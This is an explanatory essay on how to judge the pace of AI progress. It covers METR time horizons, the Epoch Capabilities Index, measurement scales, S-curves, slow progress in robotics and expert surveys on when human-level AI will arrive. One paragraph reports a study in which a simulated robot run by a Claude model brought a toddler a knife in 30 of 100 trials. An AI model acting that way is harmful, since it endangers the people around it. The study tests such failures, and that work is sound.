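# How to judge the pace of AI progress when software advances fast and robots advance slowly

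## Two impressions of AI progress and what they are meant to predict

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human intelligence. Researchers, companies and governments want to know when such machines will match people at every kind of work, and their answers depend heavily on how fast they think the field is progressing. Many AI researchers say that progress is exponential, but someone who watches robots attempt housework can easily conclude that it is slow.

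Evidence from 2026 supports both impressions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could complete software tasks that take a human programmer about 12 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). By November the best models could complete tasks that take about a working week, according to an account in The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Robots still fail at most household tasks. In a 2025 contest set in simulated homes, the best team fully completed 12.4% of such tasks (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026).

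These figures measure different things. METR's is a "time horizon", which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model is expected to complete at a given rate, here half the time. Stanford HAI's is the share of tasks completed. Each figure also describes performance at one point in time, so it doesn't show how fast performance is changing. A robot that completes an eighth of its tasks today may have completed none a year ago, or an eighth for the past ten years. The two impressions may therefore not conflict.

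### Linear, exponential and accelerating growth

Growth is linear when a quantity rises by the same amount in each equal period, and exponential when it rises by the same factor. The doubling time of exponential growth is how long the quantity takes to double. In everyday speech "exponential" has come to mean "very fast", but savings at 1% annual interest also grow exponentially, and they take about 70 years to double.

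The table follows an invented quantity that starts at 1 and grows in four different ways.

| Year | Linear: 2 more every 5 years | Exponential: doubles every 5 years | Exponential: doubles every year | Accelerating: ×2, then ×4, ×8, ×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 32 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 1,024 | 8 |
| 15 | 7 | 8 | 32,768 | 64 |
| 20 | 9 | 16 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

For about thirteen years the linear quantity stays ahead of the one that doubles every five years. Suppose now that the quantity becomes useful only when it reaches 100. Under exponential growth the waiting time is

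doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level),

and log₂ of 100 is about 6.6. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a sceptical essay on AI benchmarks, concedes this point: even a hundredfold shortfall amounts to only about seven doublings. With a doubling every year the wait is less than seven years. With a doubling every five years it is 33. The formula also shows that the two inputs differ in force, since halving the doubling time halves the wait, while halving the remaining gap saves a single doubling.

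Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress on a stated scale. On an ordinary scale, the quantity that doubles every five years accelerates, because it gains 1, then 2, then 4, then 8. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal factors, the same numbers form a straight line and show no acceleration. Only the last column of the table curves upwards on that scale. Two people can therefore agree on the numbers, yet one calls the progress "steady" and the other "accelerating" because they are using different scales.

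METR draws its chart on a logarithmic scale, and Lee thinks the point for Claude Opus 4.6, which lies above the earlier straight line, did much to create the impression that progress was accelerating. METR's confidence interval for that point ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded in April 2026 that the apparent speed-up might be real or a statistical artefact.

### Embodied tasks, manipulation and transfer

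An embodied task, such as driving or folding laundry, requires a machine to perceive its physical surroundings, work out how objects will behave and act on that judgement through a body. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difficulty this adds by putting five of Anthropic's Claude models through six everyday situations, first in writing and then at the controls of a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. At the controls, they often misread their environment, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't show how often such failures would happen in ordinary use. Comparing the written and simulated results is still informative because the situations were the same.

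Manipulation means grasping, moving and changing objects with a robot's hand or gripper. Many embodied tasks involve little of it. In Artificial Analysis' benchmark *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated humanoid. All nine models earned full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms and left its fingers open.

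Sources disagree about how good robot hands have become. Newman (2026) writes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that the human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom (separate ways its joints can bend) and some 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match it on individual properties, but he thinks none comes close to matching it on all of them. *Humanoid robots are coming*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the best robot hands now equal or exceed human dexterity. These claims could both be true, since Newman also considers sensitivity, strength and reliability.

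Transfer is a robot's success with objects, places or tasks outside its training. Rivière and Denain assess it alongside reliability, speed and cost in a review of robot abilities for the research organisation Epoch AI. The Artificial Analysis benchmark tests transfer by changing the scenes after practice. Each model practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

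A robot that is highly reliable at one task may not be able to transfer that skill to other tasks or settings. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports a claim by the French start-up Gobano Robotics that its robot folded towels for an 18-hour shift with a success rate of 99.5%. The robot did nothing else, and it worked at 68% of a human worker's pace. Even a skill as general as walking may fail on an unfamiliar floor. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* (LLMs are large language models) describes one company's robot that could walk on almost every surface but failed on a coarse, high-friction carpet. Newman warns that demonstration videos are a poor guide to both reliability and transfer, because the maker may have filmed one success in a hundred attempts or arranged the scene to suit the robot.

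### Inside view and outside view

Forecasters can take an inside view, based on the details of the case, or an outside view, based on the record of similar cases. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, takes an inside view in the Hindustan Times. He argues that AI can already chain simple acts into complex tasks, so a robot only needs to perform each act reliably. From this he infers that a robot will be able to assemble other robots like itself in less than two years.

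The outside view is discouraging. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst expected the real market for personal robots to arrive in ten years. In 2005 a South Korean minister promised a robot in every Korean household by 2020. A forecaster who knew only this record would add many years to Gajewski's date.

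Each method has a weakness. An inside view leaves out obstacles that nobody has thought of yet, such as the carpet. An outside view depends on the choice of comparison, which is unusually open here. Comparison with household robots suggests delay, but comparison with AI tests suggests the opposite, because Stanford HAI finds that models now master within months tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years. The record of premature forecasts also can't show when such forecasts will stop failing, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who compiled it, think the evidence for the robots' arrival is growing.

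### What counts as human-level AI

A date for "human-level AI" means nothing until the forecaster defines the term. Two of the most influential definitions come from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore aspects of a task in which being human is itself an advantage, as in jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

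AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) uses the same core wording, so answers from 2022 and 2023 refer to the same event. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues changed the definition, and AI Impacts cautions against direct comparison with it.

Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The jury exception and the emphasis on feasibility apply here too. Grace and colleagues point out that the two definitions are nearly equivalent, since an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task would seem able to do every job.

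The HLMI and FAOL questions were set up differently. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before estimating when FAOL would arrive, respondents had to estimate when four occupations would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

Both definitions require robots. "Every task" includes folding laundry and wiring a house, which were separate items in the survey, and "all occupations" includes surgery. The jury exception gives no relief, because nothing about being human is intrinsic to a well-wired house. The remaining words settle how good the robots must be:

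- "Unaided" rules out remote control. Neo, a home robot that Popular Science describes, attempts some chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset steers it, and chores done that way would not count.
- "More cheaply" rules out expensive successes. In one trial that Laurente-Ticong reports, an AI model directed robot arms to stand three bottles upright at an average processing cost of $164 per attempt. Better control software cut this to under $13 with the same model.
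- "Feasibility, not adoption" lowers the bar. It is enough that somebody could build the machines, even if few people buy them.
- "Machines", in the plural, leaves room for specialists. One robot need not do everything, and a towel-folder counts for towels. Transfer matters all the same, since a separate machine for every household task would hardly be cheaper than a person.

Other definitions of human-level AI require no robots because they cover only occupations that are mainly mental, or only tasks that a person could do remotely at a computer. Newman similarly describes knowledge work as activity "that can take place inside a computer". Of the survey's four occupations, AI researcher clearly fits such a definition, while truck driver and surgeon do not. Retail salespeople both talk to customers and handle goods, so a forecaster has to decide whether jobs like theirs count.

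### Three questions for a forecast

Whether the impression of exponential progress is accurate depends on which quantity is supposed to be growing. METR mainly measures software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, using self-contained tasks that a program can score. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and indicates little about dependable work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Growth may be exponential on tasks whose results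 a computer can check, but follow a different course on tasks where success is a matter of judgement.

Robots' physical skills may be improving slowly, or they may be improving quickly but still have far to go. The waiting-time formula separates these cases. A skill that must improve a thousandfold but doubles every year arrives in ten years, while one that needs only a fourfold improvement but doubles every ten years takes twenty. A low success rate today is compatible with either case, and the measurements that would distinguish them are poor. Understanding Robots professes not to know how quickly robots are advancing and doubts that anyone does. Its example is RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first. Astra excelled at tasks that call for general knowledge and struggled with precise movements, so a slightly different mix of tasks could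 have put another model on top.

The date for HLMI or FAOL depends strongly on physical tasks, because these definitions cover every task or every occupation and the slowest one sets the date. If housework or surgery comes last, faster progress in software brings the date forward only to the extent that it also speeds up robotics. It may do so. The Hindustan Times reports that Astra, which its makers did not design for the physical world, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. Under a definition limited to non-physical work, a robot's failure to load a washing machine does not directly affect the date.

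## What has to be true before progress can be called exponential

The waiting-time formula divides a target by a present level, so it works only for quantities that can be meaningfully divided, such as lengths and sums of money. Exam marks usually can't be. A pupil who gets 80% in a spelling test has twice the marks of one who gets 40%, but not necessarily twice the ability. Most published measures of AI progress begin as exam marks, so we need to know whether dividing them makes sense before we ask how fast they grow.

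### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

On an ordinal scale, numbers give only an order. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the winner led by a second or an hour. Changing the numbers loses no information as long as the order stays the same. Four models ranked 1, 2, 3 and 4 could just as well be numbered 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, so the same ranking can produce a straight line or an exponential curve, depending only on the numbers chosen.

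On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, less than 4% apart. An interval scale is enough to tell whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down, because these claims compare differences, but not whether progress is doubling, because that depends on where zero is. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles at every step, but shifting the zero by 100 turns it into 101, 102, 104, 108, which no longer doubles.

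A ratio scale, such as hours, dollars or kelvins, has equal intervals and a true zero. "Twice as capable" and "grows by the same factor each year" make literal sense only on such a scale. Repeated measurements can show whether the growth factor stays constant, but the scale's design determines whether its ratios mean anything.

### How METR turns human working time into a horizon

METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), uses 170 tasks, ranging from picking out a shell script among four file names (three seconds) to software projects of around 30 hours. Skilled people made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The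 researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. Where a task had graded scores, success meant reaching a typical human result. For each model the researchers fitted the curve

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, and t is the time the task takes a human. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

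Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a β close to 1, so the odds of success are roughly the 50% horizon divided by the task's length (h ÷ t). On a two-hour task, the odds would be about one to two, a success rate of about a third. For 99% success, the task would have to be about a hundred times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about 36 seconds. Epoch AI made the same extrapolation in a commentary on the paper, but noted that there is too little good data at such extremes to rely on it.

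Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of h against each model's release date. The points lay near a straight line, so h grew exponentially, doubling about every seven months. The choice of a 50% success rate hardly affects this result. If β is similar for all models, a stricter success rate divides every horizon by the same number, which lowers the line without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 80%.

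### How Epoch AI turns test scores into an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks together. It contains no human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. None of the benchmarks involves a physical robot. The central equation is

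score = σ(α × (C − D)).

- C is the capability of the model, and becomes its ECI.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale as C. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.
- α is the slope of the benchmark, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes D.
- σ is the same logistic function as before.

Only the scores are known at the start, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce them all. Most models have scores on only some of the tests, but models with no test in common can still be compared through others whose tests overlap with both, much as two pupils who sat different exams can be compared through a third who sat both.

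Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. So a model needs about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding ten to every C and every D changes no predicted score, and neither does halving them all and doubling every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Ratios between scores are meaningless because they depend on where zero is placed. On the published index, GPT-5 scores 1.15 times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, where zero is the difficulty of a test called WinoGrande, GPT-5 at its "high" setting scored 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, a ratio of nearly 1.5.

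Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as a linear scale, on which a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This amounts to a claim that the index is an interval scale. The FAQ adds that other quantities, such as METR's time horizon, need not be linear in the index. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of that horizon.

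### The same models on four different axes

Suppose the best model's index rises 15 points a year and the time horizon doubles with every five points. The horizon then doubles three times a year, or once every four months. The last two columns apply the ECI equation with the difficulty and slopes that Epoch AI reports for ARC-AGI and WeirdML. The other inputs are invented for illustration.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Score, steep test (slope 0.21) | Score, shallow test (slope 0.08) |
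|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 10 minutes | 0.5% | 12% |
| 1 | 135 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 150 | 10 hours 40 minutes | 72% | 59% |
| 3 | 165 | 85 hours 20 minutes | 98% | 83% |

The three measures cover the same models, yet the index rises linearly, the horizon grows exponentially and the steep test follows an S-curve. Someone who followed only the steep test would report a breakthrough in the second year and a slowdown in the third, although the index rose at a constant pace throughout.

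Real models behave in much this way. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that the logarithm of the horizon rose in a nearly straight line with capability (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Their formula is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58),

with C on the paper's own scale. The linear ECI and the exponential time horizon are therefore largely two views of the same progress.

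### The argument that capability has no good vertical axis

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that none of these axes measures how capable AI has become. In his account, a measurement has to track whatever the test measures, and that in turn has to track what people care about. A ranking can carry over even when both links are loose, but how much larger one score is than another carries over only if both are almost exact. For example, sprinting speed has a ratio scale and helps a footballer, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

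Lewis's criticism of the ECI concerns the function σ, which determines how much capability each gain in score represents. Under a logistic function with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 88% represents two units of capability, and a further rise to 95% represents about one more. Under a straight line, the second rise would represent less than a fifth as much capability as the first. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well, so the data don't establish which function is right. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the broad upward sweep would remain under either function.

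Lewis considers it a more serious problem that benchmark makers adjust their tests to current models. They have good reason to, since a test that every model passes or every model fails can't distinguish between them. Kwa and colleagues name two benchmarks, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers filtered the questions against the best models of the day. If models began to improve more slowly while new tests became better at separating models of nearly equal ability, scores could keep climbing at the old pace. The ECI equation can distinguish this case from steady progress only if we assume that σ has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from its position and stretch. Lewis doubts that chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks all share one shape. He suspects that a similar effect contributed to the apparent acceleration of 2024, when reasoning models and tests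 of reasoning arrived together.

Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of benchmarks, and the median yearly gain was 0.54 units, against 0.55 in the main analysis. They also compared benchmarks on which AI companies report results with those on which they don't. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The index evidently doesn't depend on a few tests, and the companies' choice of tests doesn't inflate it much. But a drift common to all test makers would be present in every random subset, so Lewis's objection stands. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this drift, but models outgrow fixed sets. METR, for example, calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

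Lewis objects to the time horizon for a different reason. He suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A child has to work out a multiplication that an adult remembers at once, and the adult would need weeks with a textbook to answer a question that takes a doctoral student in mathematics an afternoon. If equal steps in difficulty multiply human time, steady progress in AI ability will produce exponential growth in hours, and the exponential will come from how human time relates to difficulty. He points out that on METR's task suite, each additional 6% of the total score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

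He also points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. This is a good reason not to equate the horizon with capability, but it isn't evidence against exponential growth in the horizon itself, because any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in its whole previous history.

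Lewis does not rule out a better scale. Early thermometers disagreed too, since mercury and alcohol expand differently, and physicists reached a true temperature scale by improving theory and instruments together. He doubts that AI will have a comparable scale soon, and until then he prefers narrower questions and economic indicators.

### What rankings alone can support

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) reached a similar conclusion six months earlier, using FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems, but the score can't show whether the model became better at mathematics in general or acquired one skill that solves 60 similar problems. Lizka would use such scores to rank models and record milestones, but not to calculate rates.

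A good deal survives under that rule, as the table shows.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| This year's best model is better than last year's | A ranking |
| One company trails another by nine months | A ranking and a calendar |
| The computing needed to reach a given level falls tenfold a year | A ranking, and a ratio scale for computing |
| Machines do a task better than people | A ranking that includes people |
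| Progress sped up in 2024 | An interval scale |
| AI has come half the way to human level | An interval scale with an agreed start |
| AI is twice as capable as a year ago | A ratio scale |

The third claim is exponential but needs no unit of capability, because it describes an amount of computing that shrinks by a constant factor. Ho and colleagues tried to measure this reduction directly by grouping models of similar capability and tracking how much computing each new model in a group needed. They found a median reduction of about tenfold a year, but results for individual groups ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and they call the method unreliable.

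High-level machine intelligence is defined by comparing machines with human workers, so judging whether it has arrived also requires only a ranking. The question is therefore meaningful even if Lewis is right, but predicting the arrival date with the waiting-time formula requires a ratio scale.

### What an hour of time horizon means

Lizka is less concerned about METR's horizon than about most scores, and lists it among measures with natural units. Hours have a true zero and real multiples, so a claim that the horizon on METR's tasks, at 50% success, doubled in a given period is literally true or false, unlike a claim that the ECI doubled.

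The statement is also narrow. METR stresses that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours, or that it completes every two-hour task half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. According to Epoch AI's commentary, a similar analysis of chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, although the conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative. By contrast, on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, the best systems in 2025 completed little more than 40% of the tasks, while people succeed about 73% of the time and typically need under two minutes. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude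 across all economically valuable tasks.

A time horizon also depends on whose work is timed. When Kwa and colleagues compared people making real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A horizon in hours therefore refers to the time a competent newcomer would need, and one hour of it may be a few minutes of work for somebody who knows the project.

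An error that multiplies every task's length by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. If all measured horizons were ten times too long, the true ones would reach any given level 3.3 doublings later, or about two years at a doubling every seven months. Errors that vary with task length can change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs with estimated instead of measured times. The estimates were too low mainly for the easiest tasks, which shortened the horizons of weak models most and made growth look faster. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 104 on METR's own tasks. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the horizons themselves, provided that timing errors are proportionally similar for short and long tasks.

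### Growth of inputs and growth of results

Many exponential claims about AI concern what goes into the field: the calculations used to train a model ("compute"), the money spent, or the number of papers published, which may shape researchers' impressions more than it shapes machines. These quantities have true zeros, so the scale is no obstacle, and one estimate that Kwa and colleagues cite has training compute doubling every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. But exponential growth in an input doesn't imply exponential growth in results. Ho and colleagues describe the relation between the two as

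C = k × log F + b,

where C is capability as before, F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. The constant k sets how much capability a given multiplication of compute buys. Across three families of Llama models it averaged 0.168, though with only four models in each family the estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

Suppose compute quadruples every year while the algorithms stay the same. As compute goes from 1 to 4, 16 and 64, capability rises to 0.23, 0.47 and then 0.70 units above its starting point. Capability grows linearly even though compute grows exponentially, because the logarithm turns each multiplication of compute into an addition to capability. If compute instead rose by the same amount each year, the yearly gains in capability would shrink.

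Exponential growth in spending yields linear growth on the capability index but exponential growth in the horizon, measured in hours. Putting the equation above into the formula for the horizon gives a horizon proportional to F raised to the power 0.62. Ten times the compute then adds 0.39 units of capability, which makes the horizon about four times as long. If compute doubled every six months, the horizon would double about every ten months. Anyone describing the returns to spending therefore has to specify the measure, as they would when describing progress.

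### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Even a genuine exponential on a ratio scale may be the beginning of an S-curve, which rises ever faster, passes a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and has a ceiling L. After n of its initial doubling times it stands at

L ÷ (1 + (L − 1) × 2⁻ⁿ).

While n is small, the second term in the bracket is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, and the expression is almost exactly 2ⁿ, which is exponential growth. The ceiling has almost no effect at this stage. It matters more as the quantity grows, because the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is a tenth below its initial value, and at half the ceiling it has fallen by half.

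| Initial doubling times | Pure exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 255 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3,935 | 804 |

For the first six doubling times, no realistic measurement of AI could distinguish the three curves. METR gives this as its reason for not fitting an S-curve to the time horizon. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, and with data from only the left side of the curve, small changes in the measurements would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The good fit of an exponential so far is therefore not evidence that a ceiling is absent or far away.

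No model can score above 100% on a test, so scores must level off even if the models' abilities don't, as happens on the steep test in the earlier illustration. Flattening near 100% shows that the test has too few hard questions left to measure further improvement. Flattening in a quantity without a built-in maximum, such as the horizon, would be much better evidence that progress was slowing, provided the task suite still had tasks long enough to measure further growth.

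The effect of an unknown ceiling on a forecast depends on how close the target is to it. Growth from 1 to 100 takes 6.6 doubling times without a ceiling, 6.8 with a ceiling of 1,000, and 7.6 with a ceiling of 200. With a ceiling of 90, the quantity never reaches 100.

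## What researchers say in surveys: distance covered and dates expected

Some surveys ask AI researchers how much of the distance to human level a field has covered, and others ask when machines will reach that level. For years, the answers about distance implied a wait of centuries, while the answers about dates implied a wait of decades.

### Hanson's question about distance

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson began asking AI researchers he met how far their subfield had come in the past twenty years, compared with how far it still had to go to reach human abilities. His own answer, for the probability-related areas he knew best, was 5–10%, and he had noticed no acceleration. He inferred that, at current rates, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

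AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers Hanson had collected from about 15 people by 2017. Most answered for a single subfield, such as analogical reasoning, knowledge representation, language processing, early human vision or robotic grasping, and most answers were at or below 10%. The exceptions were an answer of 20% for language processing and two answers that put constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling) already beyond human level. Hanson chose whom to ask and asked in conversation, so his list is more like a series of interviews than a poll.

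Four of the nine people with recorded answers saw progress speeding up. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (HLAI is human-level AI) gives this count, along with three who saw a steady pace, two who saw a slowdown and six with no recorded answer. The list of responses supports it, marking four answers as positive: robotic grasping in 2014, big data analysis in 2015, and language and robotics in 2016. The summary above the list counts only one, "in the slowest moving subfield". That summary probably dates from before 2015, when grasping, at under 1%, was both the slowest subfield and the only one accelerating. A still slower subfield joined the list in 2017.

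The simplest way to turn such an answer into a forecast is to divide the twenty years by the fraction covered. A field that covers 10% in twenty years needs 200 years in total, so 180 remain. AI Impacts did this for each answer and found a median wait of 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5% given in 2012 implies that wait, because the total is 400 years, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020.

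This calculation assumes a constant rate. The last column of the table instead applies the waiting-time formula, assuming that the distance covered doubles every five years.

| Subfield and year of answer | Covered in 20 years | Years left at a constant rate | Years left if the distance doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing, 2013 | 20% | 80 | 12 |
| Knowledge representation, 2012 | 10% | 180 | 17 |
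| Analogical reasoning, 2012 | 5% | 380 | 22 |
| Robotic grasping, 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 | over 33 |

Grasping is at least 1,900 years behind language if the rate of progress is constant, but only a little over two decades behind if it keeps doubling. The researchers' estimates of distance matter far less with doubling, because a field that has covered a twentieth as much distance as another is fewer than five doublings behind.

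Nobody measured a doubling time of five years, but Hanson's second question was meant to show whether progress was accelerating. If a field had doubled its distance every five years, most of its progress over two decades would have come in the second. Three of the nine researchers said they had seen no acceleration, and two said progress had slowed. Taken at face value, their answers favour the long waits, at least for their own fields.

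### Newcomers and veterans in the 2016 survey

AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016, as part of its first Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and said how many years they had worked in it. They then estimated what fraction of the distance to human level the area had covered since they started. After excluding anyone who thought their area had already reached human level, AI Impacts had 107 usable answers out of 111. Of the respondents, 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

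The median wait was 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's list. For example, if a researcher had seen 20% of the distance covered in seven years, the whole distance would take 35 years at that rate, of which 24 remained in 2020.

Experience made a large difference.

| Time in the area | Respondents | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years |
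| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 years |

The last group is a subset of the second, and its median, based on eight answers, could easily have been decades higher or lower. Using that median does narrow the gap with Hanson's result, since he asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Some of the remaining gap may be because his list included subfields that nobody named in 2016, such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation.

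AI Impacts offers two explanations for the effect of experience. Most of the progress may have come recently, so veterans average it with many slow years, or newcomers may overestimate the significance of recent progress.

Under the first explanation, researchers who joined a field at different times can all describe its progress correctly and still expect different dates. If a field covers 0.5% of the full distance a year for fifteen years and then 3% a year for five, a researcher who was there throughout has seen 22.5% in twenty years. At that average pace, the remaining 77.5% would take another 69 years. A colleague who was there only for the last five years has seen 3% a year, and at that pace the remainder would take 26 years.

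If two people agree about where the field stands now, however, acceleration can make their estimated waits differ by at most the ratio of their career lengths, and the difference reaches that limit only if the field made no progress before the newcomer arrived. Counted from 2016, the median wait is 28 years for the least experienced group and 146 years for the most experienced, a ratio of about five. For acceleration alone to produce that ratio, a veteran of 25 years and a newcomer of five would have to agree that the field achieved nothing in the veteran's first twenty years. Some veterans may have felt that way, since neural networks had transformed speech and image recognition only a few years earlier. But that assumption is extreme, so newcomers probably overrated recent progress to some extent, or worked in faster areas than the veterans did.

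Asking both groups about the same five years would distinguish between the explanations. Without that comparison, the choice between 24 years and 142 depends largely on which past pace a forecaster expects to continue. The newcomers' figure is based on the pace in the years just before 2016, and the veterans' on the average over two decades or more.

Both figures describe the median subfield, which reaches human level while half the others are still short of it. They are therefore too early for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task. AI Impacts also found that researchers who described machine learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years, while those who described a narrow area implied 44, although one would expect the whole to take at least as long as its parts.

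### Why distance and dates might disagree

Before the 2016 survey, people who gave dates expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, while Hanson's respondents estimated that their fields had covered only a twentieth or a tenth of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts surveys, collected possible explanations for this disagreement in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015). Among other things, she suspected that Hanson's sample was too small and happened to include slow subfields or people who were hard to impress. Because he asked in person, Hanson might also have drawn out modest answers or answers that agreed with his own. Different kinds of people might also be willing to answer each question.

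The 2016 results give these explanations considerable support. That survey used a larger sample and a written questionnaire, and its answers about distance covered implied a date of 2056. The median answer to one version of the HLMI question was 40 years, which also gives 2056. The exact match is luck, since AI Impacts reports that other versions of the date question gave less consistent answers, but the two kinds of estimate no longer differed by centuries.

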